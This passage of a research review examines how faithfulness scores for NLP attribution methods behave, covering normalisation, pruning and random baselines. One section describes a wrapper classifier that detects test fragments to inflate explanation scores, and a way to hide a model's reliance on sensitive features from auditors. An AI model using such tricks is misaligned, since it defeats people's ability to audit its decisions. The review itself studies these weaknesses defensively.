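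Finding the limits takes a lot of computing. Twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders. The model's output depends only on which words are missing, so storing the results would reduce the work to 4,096 runs, but that number doubles with every extra word. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the order one word at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders at each step. Keeping five took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512 on a powerful graphics processor. They had to keep 1,000 for AG-News, perhaps because some words there matter only in combination. If the search misses the true limits, the normalised scores will also be inaccurate.

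Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare unnormalised scores across models. In one of them, Hase and colleagues trained models on text with words deleted and reported a drop in scores. Part of that drop may come from a change in the highest and lowest scores the models can get. Two other studies show that such comparisons can still be informative.

### Training for clearer gradients

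Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, changed the training of the model instead of the explanation method. At each step, they rank the words of a text by gradient and overwrite the lowest-ranked ones with the nearest high-ranked word before them. They overwrote 60% of the words in Movie Reviews, 70% in e-SNLI and 80% in FEVER. The model then minimises

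L(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where L is the usual error on the label y, x̃ is the altered text, and KL measures how far the two predicted distributions are apart. With λ set to 1, the model learns to give the right answer and also to give nearly the same answer when the words with low gradients are gone.

The table shows the ERASER scores, using AOPC, for plain gradients and integrated gradients.

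| Data set and score | Gradient: ordinary | Gradient: guided | Int. gradients: ordinary | Int. gradients: guided | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Movie Reviews, sufficiency | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.002 | 0.294 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
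| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.366 |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that guided training makes explanations more faithful, because the scores improve, clearly on Movie Reviews and by only 0.001 on FEVER. But of the two linear models, the one that relies on fewer inputs also has higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency, even though both explanations are perfect. Guided training encourages a model to rely on fewer words. It also rewards the model for keeping its answer when low-ranked words are removed, which is close to what the sufficiency test measures.

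Comparisons with random selections are more reliable, though both kinds of model share one random column. On Movie Reviews, both gradient methods are far better than random on both scores. On FEVER and e-SNLI, random selections have better sufficiency than either method, with or without the new training. The finding that guided training doesn't harm the classifier is also unaffected, because it is about accuracy, which rose slightly on all three data sets (from 88.9% to 89.8% on Movie Reviews, for example).

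Ismail and colleagues handled the problem better in their experiments on artificial time series, where they knew which inputs carried the information. They measured how well the explanations identified those inputs and subtracted a random baseline computed separately for each model, since the baselines might differ. Guided training helped one type of convolutional network with nearly every explanation method, but precision mostly got worse for transformers, the type of network behind BERT. The benefit therefore seems limited to some networks.

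### Removing attention layers

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers in each of five language models, and scored LIME and SHAP explanations on eight data sets. They concluded that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, data set and method. They did not normalise the scores, although two of the four authors had also worked on *Normalized AOPC*.

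The table gives some of their results for LIME on BoolQ.

| Model | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 0.830 | 0.316 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0 | 0.866 | 0.603 | 0.211 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 16 | 0.729 | 0.396 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
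| Llama-3 8B | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |

Removing 16 layers from Mistral lowers both its comprehensiveness score, which is worse, and its sufficiency score, which is better. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that falling confidence could partly explain such results, since it lowers both scores. With those layers removed, the model's accuracy on these yes/no questions is about 50%, the same as random guessing, so there may be little in its answers to explain.

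Qwen's sufficiency rose while its comprehensiveness fell, which falling confidence alone cannot explain. LIME may have become less faithful to the model, or the pruned model may spread its reliance over more words. Normalised scores could help to distinguish these possibilities. Removing one layer from Llama made both scores much worse, but removing four brought them almost back to their original values, while accuracy hardly changed. This pattern is inconsistent with steady damage to the explanations.

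The study shows that ERASER's scores can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same, which fits what Carton and colleagues saw during training. Its findings from other measures also hold. Pruning made the models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy in 31 of 40 combinations of model and data set, and LIME and SHAP tended to pick different top words as pruning removed more layers. But the claim that explanations became less faithful needs support from normalised scores or some other test.

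### Comparing with a random baseline

A correction that takes less work is to compare each score with that of random rankings on the same model and data. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) tested models on data from a different source than their training data and unexpectedly found that explanations often scored better there. Random rankings also scored better. In one case their comprehensiveness was 0.27, higher than that of attention (0.22) and of DeepLift, a relative of integrated gradients (0.25). The study recommends trusting a method on new kinds of data only if it beats random rankings, and treats a larger gap as a sign of greater faithfulness.

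A score's distance from random still depends on the model. Both linear models have a random score of 0.625, so their perfect explanations score 0.75/0.625 = 1.20 and 0.90/0.625 = 1.44 times as high as random. For the OR and AND models, the best ratios are 1.44 and 1.11. Subtracting the random score instead of dividing by it also gives different results for different models.

Ratios also become unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. In the results of Ismail and colleagues, plain gradients on the ordinary model have a comprehensiveness 3.6 times the random score on Movie Reviews and 7 times on FEVER. The FEVER ratio is 0.007 divided by 0.001, and because both numbers are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. If the baseline is negative, as in ERASER's results for Evidence Inference, the ratio is meaningless.

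*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) normalises each score by the null difference and then divides it by the random score, so that values above 1 are better than random for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In French, average comprehensiveness over five attribution methods was 1.510 for a French RoBERTa model and 1.055 for XLM-R, a similar model trained on 100 languages. Multilingual BERT, however, scored higher than its monolingual counterparts in most languages. With Zhao and Aletras's soft scores, which partly blank every token instead of removing some of them, the differences nearly vanished. In French, soft comprehensiveness was 1.095 and 1.099 for the two RoBERTa-type models.

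Much of the gap seems to come from how the models split text into tokens. XLM-R splits about 26% of English words into pieces, while the English RoBERTa model splits only about 8%. The usual scores are computed by removing a fixed percentage of tokens, which with XLM-R may remove only part of a word. To test the role of tokens, Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the French model's tokenizer and adapted XLM-R's embeddings to match. Average comprehensiveness rose from 1.055 to 1.370, which closed about 70% of the gap to the French model.

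## Can a high score be had without a better explanation?

Training can change a model's scores while barely changing its accuracy. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this deliberately in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raising the comprehensiveness of attention on Movie Reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 while leaving the model's predictions and explanations almost unchanged. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to optimise it.

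### A model that recognises the test

The scores are computed from three texts: the full text, the rationale alone, and the text without the rationale. The last two are fragments and easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues therefore put a wrapper around a trained classifier. The wrapper contains a second network, the case detector, which predicts which of the three texts it has received and, for a fragment, which class the rationale was for. With two classes, there are five cases, one for the full text and two for each kind of fragment.

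For a full text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's answer. It gives the rationale's class a probability of 1 for a rationale alone and 0 for a text without its rationale. The table shows the effect on the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with the rationale "superb" and the same invented probabilities as before.

| | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
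| Full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without "superb" | 0.40 | 0 |
| "superb" alone | 0.85 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | −0.10 |

Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on three versions of every training text, each labelled with its case. They used BERT for both networks, took the top 10% of tokens as the rationale, and trained a new detector for each attribution method. In the version published in 2024, they report that the detectors recognised 99% of full texts on average. The classifier's F1 score did not change on Movie Reviews or BoolQ, and the largest drop on any data set was 1.5 points.

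Attention explanations therefore hardly change either, because attention weights come from processing the full text. LIME also runs the model on texts with random deletions, which the detector could mistake for test inputs. Its explanations are certain to stay the same only if one applies LIME to the original classifier inside the wrapper.

Someone could cheat without the wrapper, since ERASER's users supply the probabilities themselves. But the wrapper would also work if someone else ran the model.

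### The limit on the two scores

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. Adding the two scores cancels out c, the confidence on the full text, and leaves m(r)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ, the confidence on the rationale alone minus the confidence without it. Both terms are probabilities, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model assigns its answer a probability of 1 when given the rationale alone and 0 when the rationale is removed. With ERASER's signs, the same quantity is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. In the example, it rises from 0.45 to 1.

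The split of the total between the two scores depends on the classifier's confidence, c. Comprehensiveness can be at most c, and sufficiency, for which lower is better in ERASER, can be no lower than c − 1. On Movie Reviews, c is close to 1, so sufficiency cannot go much below 0 and nearly all of the gain must come from comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, where confidence is lower, the wrapper improved comprehensiveness by 0.63 and sufficiency by 0.20 on average. With LIME on BoolQ, the combined score reached the maximum of 1.00 because the detector was right 99.8% of the time. The detector's accuracy was lowest on Evidence Inference, at 77.5% for one method.

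### High scores for random explanations

Hsia and colleagues also wrapped a model whose "explanations" were randomly chosen tokens. The table compares the results with those of LIME on the original model, using ERASER's sign convention for sufficiency.

| Data set | LIME: comp. | LIME: suff. | Random: comp. | Random: suff. | Random, wrapped: comp. | Random, wrapped: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
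| Evidence Inference | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| MultiRC | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| FEVER | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Wrapped random explanations beat LIME on comprehensiveness by a wide margin on all four data sets. Their sufficiency is better than LIME's on BoolQ and FEVER, equally good on Evidence Inference and worse on MultiRC.

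The table leaves out Movie Reviews because the paper prints the same random results for it as for BoolQ, and they appear to belong to BoolQ. A sufficiency of −0.12 is possible only if the confidence on full texts is 0.88 or less, but the other results for Movie Reviews imply a confidence of about 0.99. The reported average gain in sufficiency on Movie Reviews is 0.05, but without the doubtful row it is less than 0.01. For FEVER, the attention and gradient results repeat those for Evidence Inference. These mistakes do not undermine the main finding, which the remaining rows support and which follows from how the wrapper works.

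The inflated scores correctly measure how much confidence the wrapped model loses when the random words are deleted. But a user wants an explanation of the model's answers to full texts, and both models get those answers from the same classifier. The difference between 0.01 and 0.65 on BoolQ comes only from how the models respond to fragments that no user would submit.

Comparison with a random baseline would expose the wrapped random explanations. The detector receives only a fragment, so it cannot distinguish whether the missing tokens were the "explanation" or another random selection of the same size. Both would score about 0.65 on average, so the explanation would do no better than the baseline. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of written explanations, gives a general definition that fits this case. A faithfulness score is α-gameable if some model can reach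 the score α even though what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what affects its output. A random baseline is less certain to expose a wrapper built for attention or LIME, because that wrapper's detector was trained only on that method's fragments. Hsia and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, also start from the fact that people can optimise the scores, but they see it as an opportunity. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one could search directly for the explanation with the best scores, instead of using LIME, which optimises something else, and checking its scores afterwards.

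An explanation method can choose its explanations to maximise its score on a test, because it has the text and the model, which are all it needs to compute that score. This property of the tests is called solvability. A classifier can't maximise its accuracy in the same way, because it doesn't have the correct labels. For some simple tests, the best explanation method is obvious. If the test is whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the decision, no method can beat occlusion, which deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the model's confidence falls.

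Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to optimise because they depend on the whole ranking. The sentences in Zhou and Shah's experiment average 19 words, which can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion ways. They therefore used beam search, the technique that Edin and colleagues later used to find the limits of the scores. The goal is to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency:

1. Try each word as the most important one. Measure the fall in confidence when it is missing and the fall when it is the only word left, and subtract the second figure from the first.
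2. Keep the 100 words with the best results as the beginnings of 100 rankings, or all the words if there are fewer.
3. Extend every ranking by each of its unused words in turn. Measure the same difference for the enlarged group of top words, and add it to the ranking's running total.
4. Keep the 100 best totals, and repeat from step 3 until the rankings contain every word.

This works because each term in the total depends only on which words have been placed at the top so far. The search can still miss the best ranking if the first words in that ranking score poorly.

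Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences. They removed or added one word at a time over the whole sentence, so their results can't be compared with scores from ERASER's five cut-offs.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
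| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. When it kept only one ranking at each step, it took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.717 and 0.020, both better than LIME's scores.

### Does the search overfit to the scores?

A ranking chosen for its scores might exploit their details without being a better explanation. Zhou and Shah first checked for this with four other tests that delete words. Beam search needed to remove the smallest share of words to change the decision, 25.2% compared with 28.1% for LIME. Removing only its top-ranked word changed 25.0% of decisions, close to 25.5% for LIME and 26.4% for occlusion. It did worse than LIME on a test of whether the ranking matches the effect of deleting each word separately. Random rankings did best on the fourth test, which Zhou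 and Shah argue is flawed. All four tests share the basic assumption behind ERASER's scores, so good results on them are limited evidence of a better explanation.

Another worry was that beam search might find words whose removal matters only in one odd fragment. If so, slightly reordering its ranking should lower its scores sharply. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the best, even with many words out of order. They also compared the rankings with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is, and beam search agreed with the ratings better than every method except LIME.

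In the most informative check, Zhou and Shah gave sentences random labels, so that the original words were useless for prediction, and then added cues that revealed the label. Some cues were single words such as "excellent", and some were whole sentences. Others replaced common words, for example by turning every article into "the" for one class and "a" for the other. A model trained on these texts has to use the cues to do well, so the researchers knew which words an explanation should rank highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were cues. Both classes had cues in half of the tests, and only one did in the rest.

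| Planted cue | LIME: both classes | Beam search: both classes | LIME: one class | Beam search: one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Replaced words | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Beam search beats LIME once, loses twice and ties three times. Zhou and Shah conclude that the checks largely dispel the worries about overfitting, and beam search clearly does not produce nonsense. However, although it scored much higher than LIME on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, it was not consistently better at finding the words the model was known to use. At this level, a higher score seems to be of little help in judging which of two explanations is better.

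Zhou and Shah deleted words from an ordinary model's input, so some of the search's success may come from strange inputs. Madsen and colleagues repeated the search on their models trained with masked text, for which such gaps are normal. On SST-2, beam search scored 187% on their relative-area measure, and masking one token at a time scored 171%. The simpler method occasionally did better on other datasets, because beam search doesn't always find the best ranking.

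### Random search and Parallel Local Search

Hase and colleagues searched for sets of tokens instead of rankings, and ran a separate search for each score and each cut-off. The simplest method, random search with up to 1,000 selections, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five data sets and models trained with and without partly deleted texts. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten.

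Their best method, Parallel Local Search, also runs the model 1,000 times. It starts from ten random selections and improves each separately. At each step it swaps selected tokens for unselected ones, one at a time, until it reaches a selection it has not tried, and it keeps that selection only if the score improves. It was the only method that consistently beat random search, with the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in nine. On BoolQ with ordinary models, its comprehensiveness was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for random search.

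Sufficiency for the ordinary models (lower is better) was as follows.

| Data set | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.200 | −0.015 | −0.017 |
| BoolQ | 0.022 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| Evidence Inference | −0.161 | −0.171 | −0.208 |
| FEVER | −0.002 | −0.015 | −0.020 |
| MultiRC | −0.052 | −0.074 | −0.102 |

The comparison somewhat favours the searches, which had 1,000 runs for each cut-off, while LIME made one ranking with about 1,000 runs and used it for every cut-off and both scores. With only 250 runs per cut-off, search methods won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8, mostly on comprehensiveness. On very short SST-2 sentences, where Hase and colleagues could try every selection, Parallel Local Search matched the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.0001 of the best comprehensiveness. LIME's scores were 0.03 to 0.04 worse.

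Random search is easy on short texts. An SNLI input has about 24 tokens, so the 5% cut-off (rounded up) keeps two of them, and there are only 276 possible pairs. BoolQ texts have about 120 tokens here, which allows about 3.7 billion selections of six. If 1,000 random attempts are usually enough to find a good selection, probably millions of others score about as well, and a good score can't show which of them contains the words the model relied on.

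Sufficiency can also be negative. On Evidence Inference, the model was on average 0.208 more confident with the excerpts from Parallel Local Search than with the full article. Searching for the lowest sufficiency therefore tends to select one-sided excerpts over those that reproduce the model's original confidence.

Hase and colleagues also discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who describe a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for the shortest excerpt that preserves the answer "more 8s" would return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the search then has the wrong goal, and that one should define what it means for a model to use a digit and search for that instead. This seems right, but it means the scores do not fully capture what people want from an explanation. Adding comprehensiveness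 would help only partly. In a sequence with three 8s and one 1, highlighting the three 8s does well on both scores but leaves out the 1, which the model also counted.

Researchers have since used the idea for images. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) ranks the patches of an image by how they change the model's output when added to a blurred or black image. The method beat seven others by an average of 12% across 12 scores, including six it did not optimise. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on deletion and insertion scores.

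### Encoding the answer in the explanation

The problem remains when a separate model evaluates the explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proposed EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, to catch word selections that merely encode the answer. A selection is suspect if EVAL-X cannot predict the label from the selected words.

Hsia and colleagues got past it by selecting words using only the predicted label and word counts. For a review that the model called positive, they picked the words most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, within the ten-point margin they allowed below the model's own accuracy of 92.5%. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time. Many of these words are presumably real evidence for the label, so the selection is not an arbitrary code. But the selection would be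 the same for any model that gave the same answer, so it cannot explain how this model reached that answer.

### Choosing the settings

Someone can also get a better score without changing the model or the explanation, by choosing a favourable version of the test. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, using a score for which lower is better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, came last with 25.19, and plain gradients came first with 20.23. When they blurred the pixels instead, relevance propagation came first with 19.31, and gradients scored 22.96. Both replacement rules are common, so readers would have no reason to suspect either result. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across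 many settings instead of one. ERASER's scores leave similar choices open, including the replacement rule and the cut-offs.

### What this means for users and developers

The wrapper changes the model to suit the test, while a search changes only the explanation. The wrapper is unlikely to be a problem for honest users, since ordinary classifiers don't contain a case detector. Comparing several attribution methods on one fixed model remains reasonable. Comparing scores before and after a change to the model is riskier, because ordinary training can also alter how a model reacts to fragments, as Ismail and colleagues' guided training does.

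A developer who wants high scores could use the wrapper to get them for arbitrary highlights. Hsia and colleagues warn that someone could invent a fake explanation method that hides a model's biases and still scores well. Slack and colleagues (2020) had already used a similar wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. An outside tester would therefore need to run the model, score random selections on it, and try replacement rules and cut-offs that the developer did not know in advance. These checks might still fail against a detector trained on many kinds of fragments. Training on partly deleted texts also doesn't protect against manipulation if the developer controls the training.

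Searching is a sensible way to find which deletions affect a model most, and it is often no slower than LIME. But the scores that guided the search are not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. That evidence requires a test with information the search did not have, such as planted cues. Zhou and Shah would also measure whether explanations help people with practical tasks, but this measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, since even arbitrary highlights can help users, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example shows.

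A search also gives a dishonest developer a choice among explanations with similar scores. Suppose a model refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's postcode, and other details in the application give much the same information. A selection that leaves out the postcode may score almost as well as one that includes it, and the developer could present the one without it as the result of an objective search. Publishing every selection that scores close to the best would make this harder.

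## Do the scores agree with other tests of faithfulness?

Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the tests often disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of four explanations for a classifier's decision on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last and occlusion's first. Another test, based on how many top-ranked words one has to delete before the decision changes, reversed those two positions.

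### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity to find out which tests to trust. It compares real explanations with random importance values, and Zhao and Aletras later used it for their soft scores. Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε if the real explanation in a pair is more faithful than the random one with a probability above 1 − ε.

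They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three data sets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). The real explanations came from LIME, occlusion, gradients and integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the data sets.

| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
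| Does confidence track importance as words are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Does confidence track importance as words are removed? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top word change the decision? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend the two ERASER scores, which have the highest diagnosticity and need few runs. The last test looks worse than it is because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely changes a decision, so the test usually scores two explanations the same. It is too coarse for a single text, but its average over many texts could still be informative.

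Ranking explanations above random numbers is also an easy task. A test could always rank LIME above random numbers and still rank LIME and gradients in the wrong order. LIME and occlusion work by deleting words, which may make it easier for the deletion scores to distinguish them from random numbers. The figures also vary considerably between studies. Zhao and Aletras found values below 40% for both scores.

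### Nudging words instead of deleting them

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed two tests that leave the sentence whole. Sensitivity measures how little one has to change the embeddings of the top-ranked words to change the model's decision. For a set of top words r, it is

ε(r) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(e(x) + δ) ≠ y

where e(x) contains the embeddings of the text, y is the original decision, and δ may alter only the words in r. If the model relies on those words, a small change should be enough, so lower is better. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly. Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that most reduces the model's confidence. They repeat this for sets of different sizes and take the area under the resulting curve.

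Stability measures whether an explanation stays the same when the text barely changes. An algorithm replaces words with synonyms and searches for the version whose explanation differs most from the original explanation, while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original output. The score is the rank correlation between the two explanations, so a higher score means a more stable explanation.

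The table shows results for an LSTM that classifies Yelp reviews. Yin and colleagues introduced "PGD", a method that ranks words by how far their embeddings move during the small steps.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Sensitivity (lower) | Stability (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.035 | 0.217 | 14.242 | −0.242 |
| Gradient | 0.139 | 0.108 | 9.438 | 0.887 |
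| LIME | 0.378 | 0.013 | 12.504 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.750 | −0.062 | 11.725 | 0.816 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.780 | −0.062 | 12.394 | 0.849 |
| PGD | 0.166 | 0.094 | 8.943 | 0.901 |

Integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness and tied for the best sufficiency, but their sensitivity was close to random. PGD had the best sensitivity and stability but poor comprehensiveness. With BERT on the same data set, LIME had the best comprehensiveness, 0.511, and a stability of 0.002.

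Part of the difference arises because comprehensiveness gives no credit for identifying words that count against the predicted class. In one sentence that the model classified as positive, a small change to the embedding of "hate" could have made the prediction negative, so the word is important by the sensitivity measure.

Sensitivity suits some tasks better than deletion does. Yin and colleagues also tested a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". Deleting words also changed much of the rest of the parse. Its similarity to the original was about 0.8, compared with 0.95 after small changes to embeddings.

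Neither new test is neutral, though. The sensitivity test is built on PGD, which is also the method that scores best on it. An explanation can score well on stability without having anything to do with the model. For example, a method that always ranked words by their position in the sentence would get a perfect 1 whenever the synonyms were single words.

### Comparing translations

Zaman and Belinkov used translation as a natural way to change a text without changing its meaning. They trained two multilingual models, three copies of each, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They explained the models' answers to the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A program matched the words across languages and added up the scores where several words corresponded to one. For example, the score for "8pm" was compared with the sum of the scores for the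 German "20" and "Uhr". The test's result is the average rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores.

The method with the highest correlation on the translation test, 0.72, multiplied each gradient by the word's embedding and took the length of the result. LIME had a correlation of 0.04 and occlusion 0.15. Across all the methods, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.25 for the translation test, 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that deletion scores cannot properly distinguish the methods, because noise from strange inputs hides the differences.

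However, a larger spread doesn't make a test more accurate, and correlations and falls in confidence are measured on different scales. The order of the methods is more informative. For explanations of the predicted class, the published figures give a rank correlation with the translation test of about 0.69 for comprehensiveness and about 0.45 for sufficiency. The deletion scores thus put the 13 variants in an order partly similar to the translation test's, though the gaps between their deletion scores were small.

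A method can also do well on the translation test by being consistent without being faithful. The method with the second-best result, 0.70, measures only how active a layer of the network is at each word, so its scores are the same whichever output one wants to explain. Low correlations can also come from the model, which may process a translation differently from the original. Across seven languages, the correlations were higher where the model was more accurate, and lowest for Thai, at 0.14.

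### Changing the model's mind

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, start from the opposite case, a small change to the text that does change the answer. They argue that the model's reasoning must then have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They made such texts in three ways: by substituting similar words, by altering characters, and by changing details such as names and numbers. To leave out doubtful cases, they required the model to be at least 70% confident in its new answer. Their measure is

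d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is the rank correlation between the explanations before and after the change. The distance d is 0 if the order of the words stays the same and 1 if it reverses. Manna and Sett call the average distance adversarial sensitivity.

On film-review sentences with BERT, LIME scored higher than plain gradients on both adversarial sensitivity and deletion. Its distances for the three kinds of change were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.86, against 0.17, 0.18 and 0.04 for gradients, and its comprehensiveness was 0.68 against 0.36. The two tests gave different results for gradients multiplied by the input, which had a comprehensiveness of only 0.22 but distances between 0.66 and 0.86. Manna and Sett combined the results into one ranking of six methods for each test. Every method has a different place in the two rankings, but none moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is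 about 0.66.

Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong because a model may use the same word for both answers. If "not bad" becomes "not good", a faithful explanation might rank "not" highly both times. Methods that give signed scores have an advantage, because evidence for the old answer tends to become evidence against the new one, which reverses the ranking. Manna and Sett don't report a random baseline, but two unrelated random rankings would have a distance of about 0.5, well above that of plain gradients. They acknowledge that the test takes much more computation than deletion.

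By contrast, Yin and colleagues measured a stability of 0.850 for plain gradients and 0.458 for LIME on the same data set and type of model. An explanation that hardly ever changes scores well on stability and badly on adversarial sensitivity. A method could pass both tests by changing its explanation only when the model's reasoning changes, but neither test can measure that reasoning directly.

### Planting words the model must use

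An independent check requires a model whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such models by planting artificial words in the training data:

1. Take a data set such as SST-2 and add 20% more examples by copying existing texts, inserting special tokens and setting each label according to a rule.
2. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
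3. Test both on new texts in which the rule determines every label.
4. Explain the first model's answers, and count how many of the top-ranked tokens are the planted ones.

In the simplest rule, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a second rule, these tokens count only if a third token is also present. In the last rule, the order of two tokens determines the label. For rules that need two tokens, the researchers also planted single tokens in ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every text with such a token as special.

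Models trained with the planted tokens got at least 99.7% of the test texts right, while models trained without them got 50%, the same as guessing. This is strong evidence that the planted tokens determined the answers. On the original test data, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

Bastings and colleagues did not calculate deletion scores, but Yin and colleagues tested several of the same methods on SST-2 with the same two kinds of model. The table combines results from the two studies. The planted-word figures are averages over the three rules. Those for LIME use 3,000 samples, and those for integrated gradients use the baseline that worked best. "Gradient" means the length of the gradient vector for each word.

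| Method | BERT: planted words found | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: sensitivity | LSTM: planted words found | LSTM: comprehensiveness | LSTM: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.65 | 0.196 | 3.448 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.90 | 0.609 | 4.367 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.87 | 0.606 | 4.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.39 | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.89 | 0.520 | 4.327 |

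Neither comprehensiveness nor sensitivity is reliable for both kinds of model. For the LSTM, comprehensiveness correctly ranks LIME first and gradients last. For BERT, it correctly ranks the worst method last but puts gradients third, although they found nearly all the planted words. Sensitivity ranks all four methods correctly for BERT but puts gradients first for the LSTM, where they did worst.

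The comparison is indirect, because the two studies trained their models on different data. A method that finds the planted token in a model that follows one artificial rule may also do less well on a model that weighs many ordinary words. The planted-word results come from a single training run per model. Still, they agree with the planted-cue test by Zhou and Shah, in which methods with better deletion scores than LIME did not necessarily find more of the cues. Deletion scores seem able to identify a poor method, but among the better methods, a better score is only weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

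The details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in each gradient vector instead of taking its length, the share of planted words found with BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46.
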